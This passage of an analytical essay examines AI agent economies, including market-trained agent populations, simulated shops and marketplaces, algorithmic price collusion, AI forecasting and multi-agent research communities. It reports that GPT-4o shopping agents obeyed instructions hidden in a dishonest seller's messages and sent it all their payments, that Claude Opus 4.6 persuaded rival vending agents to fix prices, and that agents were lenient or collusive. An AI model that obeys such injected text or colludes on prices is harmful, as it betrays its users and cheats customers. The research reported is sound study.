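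In GEA, unrestricted agents improve by sharing experience. In the debate method, several limited agents discuss the problem but don't evolve. DOSA is a conventional program for designing chips, and OpenEvolve repeatedly rewrites a program and keeps the improvements.

On MATH, the claim that weak agents became stronger than an unrestricted one depends on the best run, which scored 57.0 per cent. The mean was 43.9, eight points below the unrestricted agent. This mean may be a little too low as a measure of the trained agents, because the means for scientific research cover tests at different stages of training, and if the MATH mean does too, it includes populations that had only begun to learn. But choosing the best stage by its test score inflates the best result. With Gemma-2-9B, a second small model, the trained population scored 45.1 and the unrestricted agent 44.3, which is practically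 a tie.

The comparison on MATH was also uneven. The population trained on 100 problems, 20 from each of five difficulty levels. The scores for the unrestricted agents are the two models' official figures, which the researchers didn't remeasure under their own conditions. A fairer test would have let a language model rewrite one unrestricted agent's prompt after the same 100 problems.

The financial and scientific tests had only 20 questions each, so a score near 50 per cent has a standard error of about 11 points. On financial research, the economy's mean was 2.5 points above GEA's score, a difference of half a question. *Economy of Minds* also reports a score of 60.0 at the end of one training run, three questions better than the unrestricted agent. On scientific research, the economy's best score of 20.0 per cent means four correct answers, against one for GEA. The economy was ahead on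 both tests, but a second set of 20 questions could easily change the size of the lead.

The chip-design result is more solid, although the improvement over the unrestricted agent was only about 9 per cent. The much larger improvement over DOSA came partly from using a language model at all, since the unrestricted agent also beat DOSA easily. On the hardest calculations, the population repeatedly found a layout that keeps partial sums in fast memory, although no one had put it in the prompts or rewarded it specifically. Chip designers already knew this layout, so the language model may have learned it from their writing.

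In the cloud test, the starting program cost about $1,035. The best economy reduced this to $657, about 29 per cent less than OpenEvolve's $930. Each training episode began with the last program that worked, so some of the saving would probably have come from repeated editing even if the agents had never changed. *Economy of Minds* emphasises that the economy needed only 30 episodes, while OpenEvolve ran for 300 iterations and took longer. But the ten episodes that the paper lists average 10.7 turns each, so 30 episodes would contain about 320 turns.

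Those turn counts also leave out the wake-up checks. The Kempner Institute's *Building an Economy of AI Minds* reports populations of 10 to 17 agents. With 14 agents, a job of ten steps needs 140 wake-up checks as well as the ten actions. Each check is short, but a single agent doesn't need any. None of the five comparisons gives both sides the same amount of computation.

### How much the prices contributed

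Yilun Du, one of the researchers, told the Kempner Institute that prices teach agents to specialise and to act only where they have the strongest advantage. Removing parts of the economy is a partial test of this. These are the results for financial research, where the population scored 45.0 per cent before training.

| Version | Mean | Best |
|---|---|---|
| Full economy | 52.5% | 65.0% |
| No auction | 48.0% | 58.5% |
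| No variation of successful agents | 33.5% | 60.0% |
| No amended or exploratory newcomers | 26.0% | 40.0% |

Removing the auction reduced the mean by 4.5 percentage points. Removing the newcomers that corrected earlier failures reduced it by 26.5 points, to far below the mean of the untrained population. An economy that removes agents and can't replace them well therefore appears to be worse than no economy. Most of the benefit seems to have come from the language model rewriting prompts. Prices may have helped direct this rewriting, since wealth still determined which agents counted as failures or successes, but the test doesn't isolate that contribution.

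Changing the size of the payments lowered scores on MATH. With ten times the rent, the mean fell from 43.9 to 41.8 per cent. With a fifth of the reward it fell to 39.0, and with four times the reward to 40.9. The best run's score fell much further, from 57.0 to between 44 and 47. The economy still worked when its parameters were wrong, but even the best runs of these versions didn't beat the unrestricted agent.

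A more informative experiment would keep the prompt-writing and replace the payments with a simple rule, such as giving every agent that took part an equal share of the reward. If the population learned just as well, prices would be unnecessary. Baum and Durdanovic came closer to this experiment when they changed their system's rules of ownership and payment but left mutation in place, and performance collapsed.

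### Whether the market favours specialists

Breadth is not always an advantage in such an economy. The researchers tested whether a generalist would take over in financial research by adding an agent that could use all four tools. It produced some offspring around the eleventh and twelfth tasks, but its family soon shrank to one agent. The families that specialised in searching company filings and the web grew to about five to eight agents each.

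*Economy of Minds* attributes the difference to how the agents' prompts developed. The filings specialist learned to check the company, the financial year and whether a figure covered the whole business or one division. The generalist accumulated broad advice about planning, checking sources and staying consistent, and didn't become especially good at anything. This resembles Holland's parsers, where a specialist wins the cases it knows best and the generalist gets the rest.

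But the experiment measures which agents multiplied, not which gave better answers. Newcomers also enter with higher bids than the agents already there, so a large family can win auctions partly by producing more newcomers. The generalist was general only in its tools, because it had to keep all its advice in one prompt. A single agent could instead store the specialists' prompts and load whichever one it needed. As the earlier proof about agents with a shared backbone showed, one model can often play every role in turn.

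The scientific population became less specialised in one respect. It began with separate agents for background knowledge, planning, carrying out the reasoning and checking it. Over 40 training tasks, descendants of one reasoning agent took part in nine of the eleven successes. Its prompt grew from four instructions to eight and came to include comparing the number of equations with the number of unknowns and substituting the answer back into the original equations, both of which had been the checking agent's job.

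The workflow often became shorter as a result. An early physics problem took ten steps and used all five roles, including an agent that wrote the final answer. A later problem about purifying proteins took three steps, although 14 agents were available. The population still used long chains on some later tasks. But an agent had learned from the market to do some of its neighbour's work, because including the checks in its own turn was cheaper than handing the job over. With more training, this could lead towards a generalist.

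People also created the first division of labour by writing the initial roles and, in the scientific task, preventing agents with the same role from acting twice in a row. The market then determined the order in which agents acted, and the prompts improved. In the Hayek machine, cleaners, stackers and closers developed from random code. The Hayek machine is therefore better evidence that specialisation can arise without a designer, though the newer system is better evidence that such a market can do useful work.

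### One frozen model underneath

The agents in each population all have the abilities of the same general language model. They differ in their prompts and in the limits that the researchers imposed. On MATH, agents could write only 64 to 256 tokens at a time, and the untrained Llama population scored 15.9 per cent. The same model scored 51.9 per cent without this limit. So even in the best run, 36 of the 41 points that the population gained only made up for the token limit.

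The experiment is still a fair test of composition, since the limited agents had to combine their work. In financial research, no agent could finish a task with its single tool. The experiment also shows modest skill acquisition. The reasoning prompt developed on cosmology, chemistry and pharmacology later helped with a spectroscopy problem, so the population had learned a reusable procedure. But the language model could probably already count equations or check an answer, and the economy taught it when to do so.

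This weakens the experiment as evidence for patchwork AGI. Agents that share one backbone model can find better ways to use it, but there is no sign that they can gain skills beyond the model's range. *Economy of Minds* acknowledges that keeping the weights fixed may limit progress on tasks that need new skills or ways of representing a problem. A stronger test would use agents with different models, private data or tools that they couldn't simply share, and would let payments influence how the models are trained.

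Training a neural network end to end solves a credit-assignment problem similar to the one prices would have to solve among agents, and Pallavi Sudhir and Tran-Thanh show how closely the two are related. Suppose one more company filing lets a parser produce three extra figures, which sell for 2 each. The parser can pay up to 6 for the filing. If a search request finds half a filing on average, the search agent can pay up to 3 per request. These limits come from multiplying the rates backwards from the final sale. Backpropagation uses the same calculation to work out how each connection in a network affected its error.

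A network can make this calculation in one pass and learn the direction in which to change every weight. A market has to discover its prices by trading, and an agent that makes a loss learns that something was wrong but not what to change. Prices have the advantage when nobody can see inside the agents. They could reward a human expert, an ordinary program or another company's model, none of which a developer could train end to end as part of one large network. This advantage hardly matters when the agents are groups of prompts on a single model.

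### What the theorems prove

*Economy of Minds* proves that, in a situation that keeps recurring, the highest bid among lasting agents ends up close to the value of the best available specialist. The remaining gap is at most the largest amount by which a newcomer outbids its rivals. The proof assumes that a nearly optimal specialist always has some chance of appearing, a condition the Hayek machine couldn't meet in practice on Rubik's cube. The proof also assumes that an agent's earnings follow a stable pattern, which is doubtful while the population is learning, because those earnings depend on what the next agent bids.

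Other results describe a market that has already settled. Pallavi Sudhir and Tran-Thanh report that Chang and colleagues (2020) used Vickrey auctions, in which the highest bidder wins but pays the second-highest bid, and proved that the agents together make the best possible decisions at an equilibrium, where no agent could gain by changing only its own bid. This result is encouraging about the incentives, but a population might take far too long to reach that equilibrium, or never reach it.

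The most ambitious results concern markets that draw on an endless supply of traders. Garrabrant and colleagues (2016) designed a logical inductor, which assigns probabilities to mathematical statements. It treats each probability as the price of a ticket that pays out, roughly speaking, if someone proves the statement. They proved that no trader whose computing time grows at a moderate (polynomial) rate can exploit this market, meaning that it can't make unlimited gains while risking only a limited loss. If such a trader could find a pattern that predicts which statements turn out to be true, the prices would eventually reflect it.

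Oesterheld and colleagues (2023) apply a similar idea to decisions. In their boundedly rational inductive agent, traders bid for the right to make each decision, and the highest bidder makes it. In the long run, the agent doesn't keep expecting more reward than it gets, and it doesn't keep ignoring a strategy whose predicted reward is higher and proves accurate when tested. Both results support a version of the claim that prices can teach, because they use "no trader can beat the market" to define sensible belief or choice for a reasoner with limited computing time.

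These guarantees don't show that a practical market would become general, because they hold only in the limit. A useful trader may take an extremely long time to enter or to become rich enough to affect prices. There are about 10³⁰ different programs that are 100 bits long, about the length of a dozen typed characters. A market that tried a billion of them every second would need about 40 trillion years to try them all. A logical inductor must also find prices that take account of every trader it has admitted so far, which makes the known method far too slow to use.

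These markets are general because their supply of traders includes every strategy within the computing limit, however broad. A population of 10 to 17 prompts doesn't have that supply. Language models find new members much faster than random mutation did, but the theorems don't apply to members that a language model would never write.

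## What happens when AI agents trade with one another

The payments in the Hayek machine and in *Economy of Minds* determined which agents acted and which went bankrupt. Hayek himself argued that people also learn from prices, as tin users learn that tin is scarce without asking why. A population of AI agents would get this benefit only if its prices reflected knowledge that no single agent had. Researchers have begun to look for evidence of this by having agents run shops, haggle, trade shares and bet on the news.

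### When a price carries knowledge

Suppose 100 agents trade a contract that pays £1 for every tonne of tin a mine ships this month, and the mine will ship 100 tonnes. Each agent's estimate is typically wrong by 20 tonnes (the standard deviation), and the price settles at the average estimate. If the agents' errors are independent, they mostly cancel out, and the price is typically wrong by £20/√100, or £2.

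Now suppose the agents share a backbone model and read the same news. Each agent's error has a part common to all of them, typically 10 tonnes, and a part of its own, typically 17.3. Each agent is as accurate as before, because √(10² + 17.3²) = 20. But averaging shrinks only the private part, to 1.73, so the price is typically wrong by √(10² + 1.73²), or about £10. Four independent agents would do equally well, and another million agents like the first hundred would make almost no difference. For N traders with typical error σ, and a correlation of ρ between any two traders' errors,

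typical error of the price = σ √(ρ + (1 − ρ)/N).

In the example, ρ is 0.25. A price is therefore informative only if traders know different things and act independently. It is doubtful that language models meet these conditions, since they choose the same wrong answers far more often than they would by chance.

Traders also have to lose money when they are wrong. *Learning Performance of Prediction Markets with Kelly Bettors* (Beygelzimer, Langford and Pennock, 2012) analyses traders who size their bets to make their wealth grow as fast as possible in the long run. The market price is the average of the traders' beliefs, weighted by wealth. Suppose A and B have £50 each, and a contract pays £1 if some event happens. A thinks the event 90 per cent likely and B thinks it 50 per cent likely, so the price is 70p. If the event happens, A ends up with about £64 and B with £36. If they give the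 same probabilities for the next event, the price will be 76p, because A now has more of the wealth. The traders' wealth changes exactly as the weights do in the mixture of predictors described earlier, so with N traders the market's total surprise would also stay within log₂ N bits of its best trader's.

Even under these conditions, a market can fail to combine what its agents know. For example, a contract might pay £1 if exactly one of two coins landed heads, with one agent seeing the first coin and another seeing the second. Together they know whether it will pay, but each still thinks the chance is 50 per cent, so neither has a reason to move the price from 50p. They would do better to sell each other what they saw. This matters when a general intelligence is made up of specialised agents, because they often hold facts that are useless until somebody puts them together.

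### Two proposed economies

In *Virtual Agent Economies*, Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues (2025) describe "sandbox economies", linked digital markets in which agents pay one another. They expect these markets to coordinate research, robots and personal assistants, among other things. For example, a laboratory's agent might pay another organisation's agent for data, a simulator or time on an instrument. This would resemble research funding, but with faster decisions about much smaller sums.

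In the robot example, robot A pays robot B to do a job near B. Before agreeing, B pays a third agent, C, for a summary of where other agents are, which helps B judge whether A's offer is fair. So even here, B needs more information than the price. In the example with assistants, two people want the same holiday accommodation. One person's assistant gives way in exchange for a payment in the agents' currency, which it can later spend on something its user cares about more.

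Each example involves dispersed knowledge, such as where a robot is or how much someone wants to be near the beach. Better models wouldn't remove this, because a model can't learn from training where robot B is this morning. Tomašev and colleagues also want people to design these markets deliberately, with auctions for sharing resources fairly and "mission economies" that direct agents towards public goals. They worry about a repeat of the 2010 "flash crash", when automated trading is thought to have set off a sudden collapse in share prices. A separate currency for agents might help to contain such a crash, though an agent economy with no connection to the human one would be useless.

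In *An Economy of AI Agents*, Hadfield and Koh (2025) focus more on the existing economy and consider what happens when agents shop, set prices and bargain for people. An agent that misunderstands its user may buy the wrong things, and if many agents do this, prices may stop reflecting what people want. They note that this price distortion disappears if markets are large and the agents' mistakes are independent and average out to zero, but not if, for example, agents are systematically biased towards certain marketplaces.

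Agent markets could also end up with a much smaller role. AI agents share information almost instantly, developers may be able to design them not to shirk, and a firm can copy an improvement to all its agents at once. If the cost of coordinating inside firms falls faster than the cost of trading between them, Coase's argument predicts larger firms. More of the division of labour would then take place in pipelines.

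### Agents that sell and agents that shop

Early experiments mostly tested whether agents could trade competently at all. *Vending-Bench* (Backlund and Petersson, 2025) gave agents $500 to run a simulated vending machine business, where they had to order stock, set prices and pay a daily fee. The best model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, finished with an average net worth of about $2,218 over five runs, compared with $844 for the one person who tried it. But every model had runs that went badly wrong. An agent might assume an order had arrived when it hadn't, fail to recover, and stop running the business.

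In *Project Vend* (2025), Anthropic had a Claude model nicknamed Claudius run a real shop in its San Francisco office for about a month. Claudius chose the stock, set the prices and dealt with customers. The shop's net worth fell from $1,000 to below $800. Claudius sold metal cubes for less than they cost and gave discounts to customers who argued for them. When a customer offered $100 for a six-pack of a soft drink that costs about $15 online, Claudius said it would keep the request in mind. Hayek thought markets supply this kind of information, but it is useful only if traders act on it.

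In the second phase, Anthropic used newer models, gave Claudius better tools for tracking costs, and made it follow procedures such as checking prices and delivery times before quoting. The business then made money in most weeks. Anthropic also added two agents. One acted as chief executive. Discounts fell by about 80 per cent, but the chief executive approved requests for lenient treatment of customers about eight times as often as it refused them. This fits the earlier point about checking, since the chief executive and Claudius ran on the same kind of model and probably shared its tendency to please. The other agent made branded merchandise, a different job from Claudius's, and was more successful.

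Most of Claudius's customers were people, but in *Magentic Marketplace* (2025), Bansal and colleagues, mostly at Microsoft, used agents as both buyers and sellers in a simulated market. Agents for 100 customers searched among 300 businesses, such as restaurants, messaged some of them, and chose an offer. Agents running on the best models came close to the best possible outcome for their customers when search results were perfect, but did worse with more realistic search. Showing them more businesses didn't lead to better choices.

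All the models also tended to accept the first offer they received. Bansal and colleagues estimate that this made a fast reply 10 to 30 times more valuable to a business than a better offer. If buyers behave like this, sellers will invest in speed, and prices will be a poor guide to who provides the best meal. A bias that every buyer shares also violates Hadfield and Koh's condition, because adding more buyers won't average it out. Some models were also easy to manipulate. When a dishonest business hid instructions in its messages, agents running on GPT-4o sent it all their payments, while those running on Claude Sonnet 4 resisted.

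In Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026), Claude agents interviewed 69 employees about what they wanted to buy and sell, then bargained over real goods on their behalf, with a budget of $100 each. The agents made 186 deals worth a little over $4,000 in total. In parallel runs, Anthropic gave some employees a stronger model than others. The stronger model got better prices, but people with the weaker one didn't notice that they had done worse. Tomašev and colleagues cite similar findings from simulated negotiations, and worry that unequal agents would widen the gap between rich and poor users.

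*Project Deal* is the clearest example among these trials of agents trading on dispersed knowledge, because each agent knew only its own user's wishes. One agent with access to all 69 interviews could probably have arranged the same exchanges, perhaps better. But people might not want to tell a single agent the lowest price they would accept, which would be a good reason to keep the agents separate.

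### Simulated share markets

Share markets allow a more direct test, because the experimenter knows what the shares are worth. In a classic experiment, people trade a share whose value they can work out from its expected dividends, and they often push the price far above that value before it crashes. *LLM Agents Do Not Replicate Human Market Traders* (Henning et al., 2025) repeated this experiment with language models. Prices stayed close to the true value, with only small bubbles, whether all the traders used the same model or several models competed. The models' strategies also varied less than people's.

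The result suggests that the models can do the arithmetic, but it is little evidence of whether they can pool knowledge. Every trader already had the information needed to work out the value, so the price gave them no new information. Similar strategies are harmless when all the traders are right, but would be dangerous if they all misread the same announcement.

Agents' behaviour also depends heavily on their instructions. In *Can Large Language Models Trade?*, Lopez-Lira (2025) told some agents to buy shares that looked cheap and others to follow rising prices. The agents kept to their strategies, and the markets produced both accurate prices and bubbles. In such a simulation, the prompts largely determine how much variety the market has.

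Herding happens when traders ignore what they know and copy the crowd, which keeps their own knowledge out of the price. Hansen and Lee (2025), in *Financial Stability Implications of Generative AI*, gave language models a herding task that psychologists and economists had used with people. The models relied more on their private information than people had. But they could also learn from the crowd when the instructions emphasised profit, which is sometimes sensible. The main danger with AI traders may therefore be that they separately reach the same mistaken view, more than that they copy one another.

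Spyros Galanis, in *Information Aggregation with AI Agents*, comes closest to testing the claim. He gave agents different private clues and let them trade a contract, then measured how far the last price was from the truth. The typical market combined the clues well in simple cases, but did much worse when the agents had to work out what other traders knew. More capable models produced more accurate prices and made more money. Letting the agents talk to one another made little difference. So AI agents can pool knowledge through prices, at least when each clue points fairly directly towards the answer.

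### When agents keep prices wrong

The errors so far have been accidental, but traders can also keep prices uninformative because they profit from it. In *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion*, Calvano and colleagues (2020) had simple learning programs set prices for competing firms in a simulated market. Each program kept a table of how profitable each price had been in each situation. It usually picked the most profitable price and sometimes tried another at random. The programs couldn't communicate, and nobody had told them to cooperate.

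The pricing programs still learned to charge high prices. On a scale where each firm would earn 10 under competition and 20 if they acted as a monopoly, the programs typically earned between 17 and 19. When Calvano and colleagues forced one program to cut its price, the other cut its own in response, and both then returned to the high price over several rounds. The second program's cut looks like a punishment that makes undercutting unprofitable, which is how human cartels survive.

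Critics doubt that this would happen in real markets. The programs needed hundreds of thousands of rounds before their behaviour settled, and a shop that tried random prices for that long would go out of business. Den Boer, Meylahn and Schinkel argue in *Artificial Collusion* (2022) that the high prices depend heavily on the particular learning method and its settings. Other researchers found that programs trained together often stop colluding when they meet a new rival. Hadfield and Koh report work suggesting that the programs explore too little, so they stop trying competitive prices too early and never learn that undercutting would be profitable. If so, customers still pay more, but the cause is poor learning rather than collusion.

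Language models weaken the objection about speed. *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models* (Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer, 2024) found that agents running on GPT-4 quickly reached high prices, and that harmless-looking changes to the wording of their prompts affected how high those prices were. Andon Labs reported in 2026 that, in a version of its Vending-Bench test with several competing vending machines, Claude Opus 4.6 persuaded its three rivals to charge the same prices and wrote approvingly when they did. Outside simulations, profit margins in German towns with two petrol stations rose after both stations seemed to have adopted pricing software, but not after only one had.

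Collusion among traders matters more for pooling knowledge than collusion among shops does. Suppose two traders know that a share priced at £100 is worth £110, and each share they buy raises the price by £1. If each buys whatever is most profitable given the other's purchases, they buy 3⅓ shares each, and the price rises to about £106.70. If they collude and buy only 2½ each, the price reaches only £105, but each makes £12.50 instead of about £11.10. They gain because the price reflects less of what they know.

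Dou, Goldstein and Ji found in *AI-Powered Trading, Algorithmic Collusion, and Price Efficiency* that learning programs can settle into this kind of restraint without communicating. In some simulated markets, the programs learned to punish a rival that traded too aggressively. In others, a run of bad luck made the programs permanently abandon aggressive trading, even though it would have been profitable. Both patterns made prices less accurate. These were again simple programs in a stylised market, and a new trader with the same information could break up the arrangement by buying more. But if one company supplied most of the traders, new traders might behave like the existing ones. Hadfield and Koh suggest that such a company could profit from selling agents that are good at keeping prices high.

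### Forecasting for points and money

AI forecasters are the best evidence that agents have information worth including in a market price. On 5 September 2026, an AI system won the Metaculus Cup for the first time. The Cup is a seasonal contest on the forecasting platform Metaculus, in which people and bots give probabilities for events such as elections and disease outbreaks. According to Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters*, AI systems also came second and fifth. Jeffrey Liang built the winner in under 150 hours for a couple of thousand dollars. It beat four start-ups that had together raised more than $15 million.

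The article doesn't identify the model or models behind Liang's bot, so the win isn't evidence that a combination of models forecasts better than one. Some of the start-ups do combine language models from different firms, which investigate parts of a question and debate the answer. *The AI Superforecasters Are Here*, from Astral Codex Ten, describes the usual design as one frontier model with a program that guides it through research and may start subagents. In one demonstration, FutureSearch's system had started three subagents and read 16 websites within two minutes. This design is a pipeline, in which the subagents report to the system that started them and gain nothing by disagreeing with it.

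Forecasting tournaments show what happens when someone pools many bots' opinions without a market. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) compared bots with ten professional forecasters in a separate Metaculus contest. A team of the ten best bots scored 0.26 points per question below the professionals, a gap easily explained by chance. A team of all 274 bots scored 12.08 points below them, because most of the added bots were worse forecasters. A market would handle this better in principle, since weak traders lose money and influence, as B did in the earlier example. Giving the same 274 bots play money to trade with would be an easy way to test this.

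Evidence on mixing models is limited. Metaculus's survey of bot makers, *What AI forecasting strategy works best* (2026), compared design choices with scores for about 40 bots. Bots that combined several models scored very slightly worse than the others (a correlation of −0.10), and bots that used GPT-5.4 for their final forecast scored better (+0.42). Neither result was statistically significant after correction for the 33 comparisons. *AI forecasting in 2026* reports that 86 per cent of the winners in autumn 2025 averaged several forecasts, but this is weak evidence without knowing how many losers did the same. So far, the choice of main model seems to matter more than the number of models.

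Some forecasters have also bet real money on Kalshi, a prediction market. FutureSearch had made 6 per cent on a $100,000 portfolio since June. A founder of another start-up, Preseen, turned $35 into $1.94 million in seven months. That was the sixth-best return in Kalshi's history, so he is not a typical user, and luck may explain part of it. But a trader who makes money this way usually does so by buying underpriced contracts, which pushes their prices in the right direction. AI therefore probably added knowledge to the market in these cases.

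It did so in a market made up mostly of people. Preseen's other founder said in The Straits Times' *Start-ups are betting on AI to predict the future* that AI systems would soon dominate sites like Kalshi. Prices might then become more accurate because the AI forecasters are good, or less accurate because they run on a few underlying models and read much the same sources. The bots in Metaculus's survey that looked up similar questions and existing markets tended to score higher, though again not significantly. Relying on existing markets works well while somebody else does independent research, but if every trader starts from the current price, it will stop reflecting new information.

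Agents don't always bet on what they believe, either. Stair AI (2026) had 56 agents bet on World Cup football matches on Polymarket, another prediction market, for 39 days. It reports that 68 per cent of them would have finished with more money if they had sized their bets to fit their own stated probabilities. It also reports that 24 per cent of bets went against the result that the agent's own reasoning most supported. Some of those bets may have been sensible, because an agent that gives a team a 60 per cent chance of winning should bet against it if the market price implies 75 per cent. The 68 per cent figure is more worrying, because the market price can't reflect what an agent knows but doesn't trade on. Stair AI sells software for auditing agents, so it has an interest in finding such mistakes.

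### Combining knowledge and gaining skills

Galanis's simple markets are the best evidence here for composition, because their prices reflected a combination of clues that no single trader had. This composition was limited, since the agents combined only facts, and any of them could have answered the question if given all the facts. The financial report needs agents that combine different kinds of work. Of these trials, only the second phase of *Project Vend* had much of that, and there Anthropic decided which agents to add and what each would do.

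Whether AI agents acquire skills by trading remains almost untested. The shops and bots improved, but mostly because people switched to better underlying models and rebuilt the bots. In Metaculus's contests, the best bots trailed professionals by 20 points per question in the second quarter of 2025 and by 0.26 in the summer of 2026. Hindustan Times describes start-ups that rerun their systems on past questions with different instructions and keep what works. This is a way of learning from mistakes, but the firms run the process and it doesn't require a market.

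The two results on agents that learn for themselves are discouraging. Galanis found that when he told agents how they had done in earlier markets, their prices became less accurate and they made less money. Metaculus's survey found no advantage for bots whose makers had let a language model experiment on part of the system with a way to score its attempts (a correlation of 0.04). Neither result rules out learning over a longer period, and the agents didn't pay for training from their own earnings in either case.

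A proper test would let successful agents spend their profits on data, tools or training, and would run long enough for that spending to pay off. The experimenters would then add customers who want something no agent sells, as the town's residents wanted heat pumps, and would not intervene further. If an agent learned to supply it because customers were willing to pay, the market would have produced a new skill.

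## What communities of AI researchers have achieved

In a scientific ecology, agents publish their results instead of selling them. Each member can rely on results that others found and checked, so the community can know far more than any one member. Groups of AI agents have begun to do research this way, mainly in mathematics and AI, where they can do all their work on a computer.

### Dividing researchers between rival methods

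A community can pursue several methods at once, including some that most members think inferior. The philosopher Philip Kitcher analysed this in *The Division of Cognitive Labor* (1990). Suppose ten researchers want to solve a problem and there are two methods. Method A has an 80 per cent chance of success if all ten use it and 79 per cent if eight do, since the last two hardly help. Method B is worse, but two researchers would give it a 30 per cent chance. If the methods succeed or fail independently, dividing the group eight to two gives

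chance of a solution = 1 − (0.21 × 0.70) ≈ 0.85.

That is five points better than assigning all ten researchers to method A. But if each researcher asks only which method is better, all ten will choose A.

Kitcher argued that a desire for credit can correct this. Suppose the methods that succeed share the credit equally, and the researchers who used each method divide its share equally among themselves. If all ten researchers work on A, each can expect 8 per cent of the credit. A researcher who works alone on B might have a 20 per cent chance of success, and success would bring all the credit if A failed and half if A also succeeded. That researcher can expect about 12 per cent of the credit, so an ambitious researcher would switch to B while still believing that A was better.

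AI agents may need such an incentive more than people do. Human scientists disagree about which methods are promising, partly because they had different teachers and careers, whereas copies of one model will tend to agree. An orchestrator could assign two of the copies to B only if it knew that B existed.

### Publication and replication

Publishing results, including failures, saves other researchers from repeating work, but it also spreads mistakes. Suppose agents test 1,000 ideas, of which 100 are right, and their tests pass 80 per cent of the right ideas and 5 per cent of the wrong ones. They will publish 80 true results and 45 false ones, so over a third of the published results will be wrong. If other agents repeat every published experiment and the community keeps only the results that pass again, about 64 true results and 2 false ones will remain.

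Repeating a test filters out false results only if the second test's errors are independent of the first's. If both agents misuse a statistical method because they run on the same model, most of the 45 false results will survive. Criticism can catch some of these, because a reader may notice a badly designed experiment even when repeating it would give the same answer.

Agents also need a reason to check old results when they could be looking for new ones. *A Society of Researchers* (2026) describes a proposal called MACC, in which agents share a board and earn rewards both for results and for successfully reproducing other agents' results. The paper itself proposes populations of thousands of long-lived research agents, with explicit rules for roles, computer time, review, reputation and shared memory.

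### When less communication helps

Even honest, accurate reports can mislead a community if everyone sees them at once. Zollman's *The Communication Structure of Epistemic Communities* (2007) showed this with an agent-based model, a program that simulates individuals following simple rules so that researchers can see what happens to the whole community (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, *Agent-Based Modeling in the Philosophy of Science*, 2023). Zollman's simulated scientists choose between two methods and learn from their own results and those of their neighbours. If early bad luck makes the better method look worse and everyone sees those results, they may all stop testing that method and never discover the mistake.

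In a small example, an old method succeeds half the time and a new one succeeds 60 per cent of the time, though nobody knows this yet. Six agents each try the new method five times. An agent gives up the new method if fewer than half of the trials it knows about succeeded.

| | All six share their results | Each sees only its own |
|---|---|---|
| Trials behind each decision | 30 | 5 |
| Chance that a given agent gives up the new method | 9.7% | 31.7% |
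| Chance that all six give it up | 9.7% | 0.1% |

When six agents share all their results, each makes a better decision, but they all make the same one, so about one time in ten the group abandons the new method for good. Without sharing, about two of the six will probably return to the old method and use it until they hear how the others are doing. It is almost certain that at least one agent will keep using the better method, but the group takes longer to agree on it. Zollman found the same trade-off between reliability and speed in his simulations.

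Sharing evidence less widely can substantially improve a group's chance of finding the better method. In simulations, ten researchers compared a new method that succeeded 50.1 per cent of the time with an old one that succeeded 50 per cent of the time. The group settled on the better method 89 per cent of the time when everyone shared evidence, and 97 per cent of the time when each researcher shared with only two neighbours. But philosophers who varied the settings found that the benefit was fragile, and concluded that reducing communication is poor general advice. When the difference between the methods is bigger, it is harder to miss, however many people share the evidence.

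*Collective Cognition in Hybrid Groups* (2026), a review of research on groups of people and AI systems, reports some evidence that groups of language models do best with a moderate number of links between members. Too few links prevent the models from pooling what they know, while too many spread every error to the whole group. When agents could choose their own contacts, those with similar values formed closed clusters that did worse on complex problems. *Collaborative Spatial Learning with Multi-LLM Agents in Networked Social Experiments* (2026) cautions, based on earlier work, that the same network can help or hinder a group depending on how its members use what they hear.

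In the example above, the group could share everything and still avoid the trap if one agent kept using the new method whatever the results. That would be Kitcher's division of labour again, and it would be less wasteful than hiding results from the other agents.

### Laboratories with assigned roles

Several of the best-known groups of AI research agents are pipelines. *AgentRxiv* (Schmidgall and Moor, 2025) describes two of them. In the Virtual Lab, agents acting as chemists, biologists and other experts worked with human scientists to design nanobodies, small proteins that can bind to the COVID-19 virus. Laboratory tests of the designs were promising. Google's AI co-scientist uses several agents to propose hypotheses and research plans, and some of its hypotheses have held up in biomedical tests.

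*Harnessing the Collective Intelligence of AI Agents in the Wild* (Bianchi, Kwon and colleagues, 2026) describes the agents in the Virtual Lab as copies of one model with fixed roles. A single agent that plays each role in turn might therefore be able to replace them. The laboratory work made the results convincing, because it could show that a design was bad even if every agent liked it.

A pipeline can also check its own work in mathematics. *Automated Conjecture Resolution with Formal Verification* (Ju, Gao and colleagues, 2026) combines two systems, Rethlas and Archon. In Rethlas, one agent writes a proof in ordinary mathematical language and another looks for errors, and they repeat this until the second agent finds no more. Archon then translates the proof into Lean 4, a formal language in which a program can check every step. With almost no human help, the two systems settled an algebra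 question that D. D. Anderson had posed in 2014.

The agents' success also depended on earlier work by human mathematicians. Rethlas can search about 13.6 million statements from mathematical papers, and it found a result by the mathematician Jensen that became a key part of the proof. On another problem, Rethlas found a proof, while GPT-5.5 Pro, used through its ordinary web interface, gave a completely wrong one. Rethlas normally runs on the older GPT-5.4, so its search tools and checking probably made up for the weaker model, though one problem is very little evidence.

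Anthropic's Frontier Red Team has suggested that pipelines are ahead because agents work together efficiently when each can treat another as a tool, sending a clear request and getting a clear response. Agents do much worse as long-lived equals with their own goals and no hierarchy, which is how an open research community needs them to work.

### A shared library of papers

AgentRxiv is partway between a pipeline and a community. Each "laboratory" is a pipeline of agents with roles such as professor and PhD student, but nobody coordinates the laboratories. They upload papers to a shared server and search it for papers to build on. Schmidgall and Moor asked the laboratories to find prompting methods that would help GPT-4o mini, a small model, solve more of the 500 problems in the MATH-500 mathematics benchmark. Each laboratory wrote 40 papers.

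| Arrangement | Best accuracy |
|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini with no special technique | 70.2% |
| One laboratory that couldn't read its earlier papers | 73.8% |
| One laboratory that could read them | 78.2% |
| Three more such laboratories, working alone | 77.4% on average |
| Three laboratories that shared papers | 79.8%, or 78.7% on average |

The largest gain, 4.4 points, came from letting a laboratory read its own earlier papers. A single agent with well-kept notes could get the same benefit. Sharing between laboratories raised the average by only 1.3 points, or six or seven problems out of 500. The three laboratories cost about $280 in total, while one alone cost $92.

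Sharing did save time. The three laboratories reached 76.2 per cent after seven papers, while the single laboratory needed 23. But if that means seven papers each, the three wrote 21 in total, so the total effort was nearly the same. Laboratories occasionally wasted effort by trying the same idea before either had published.

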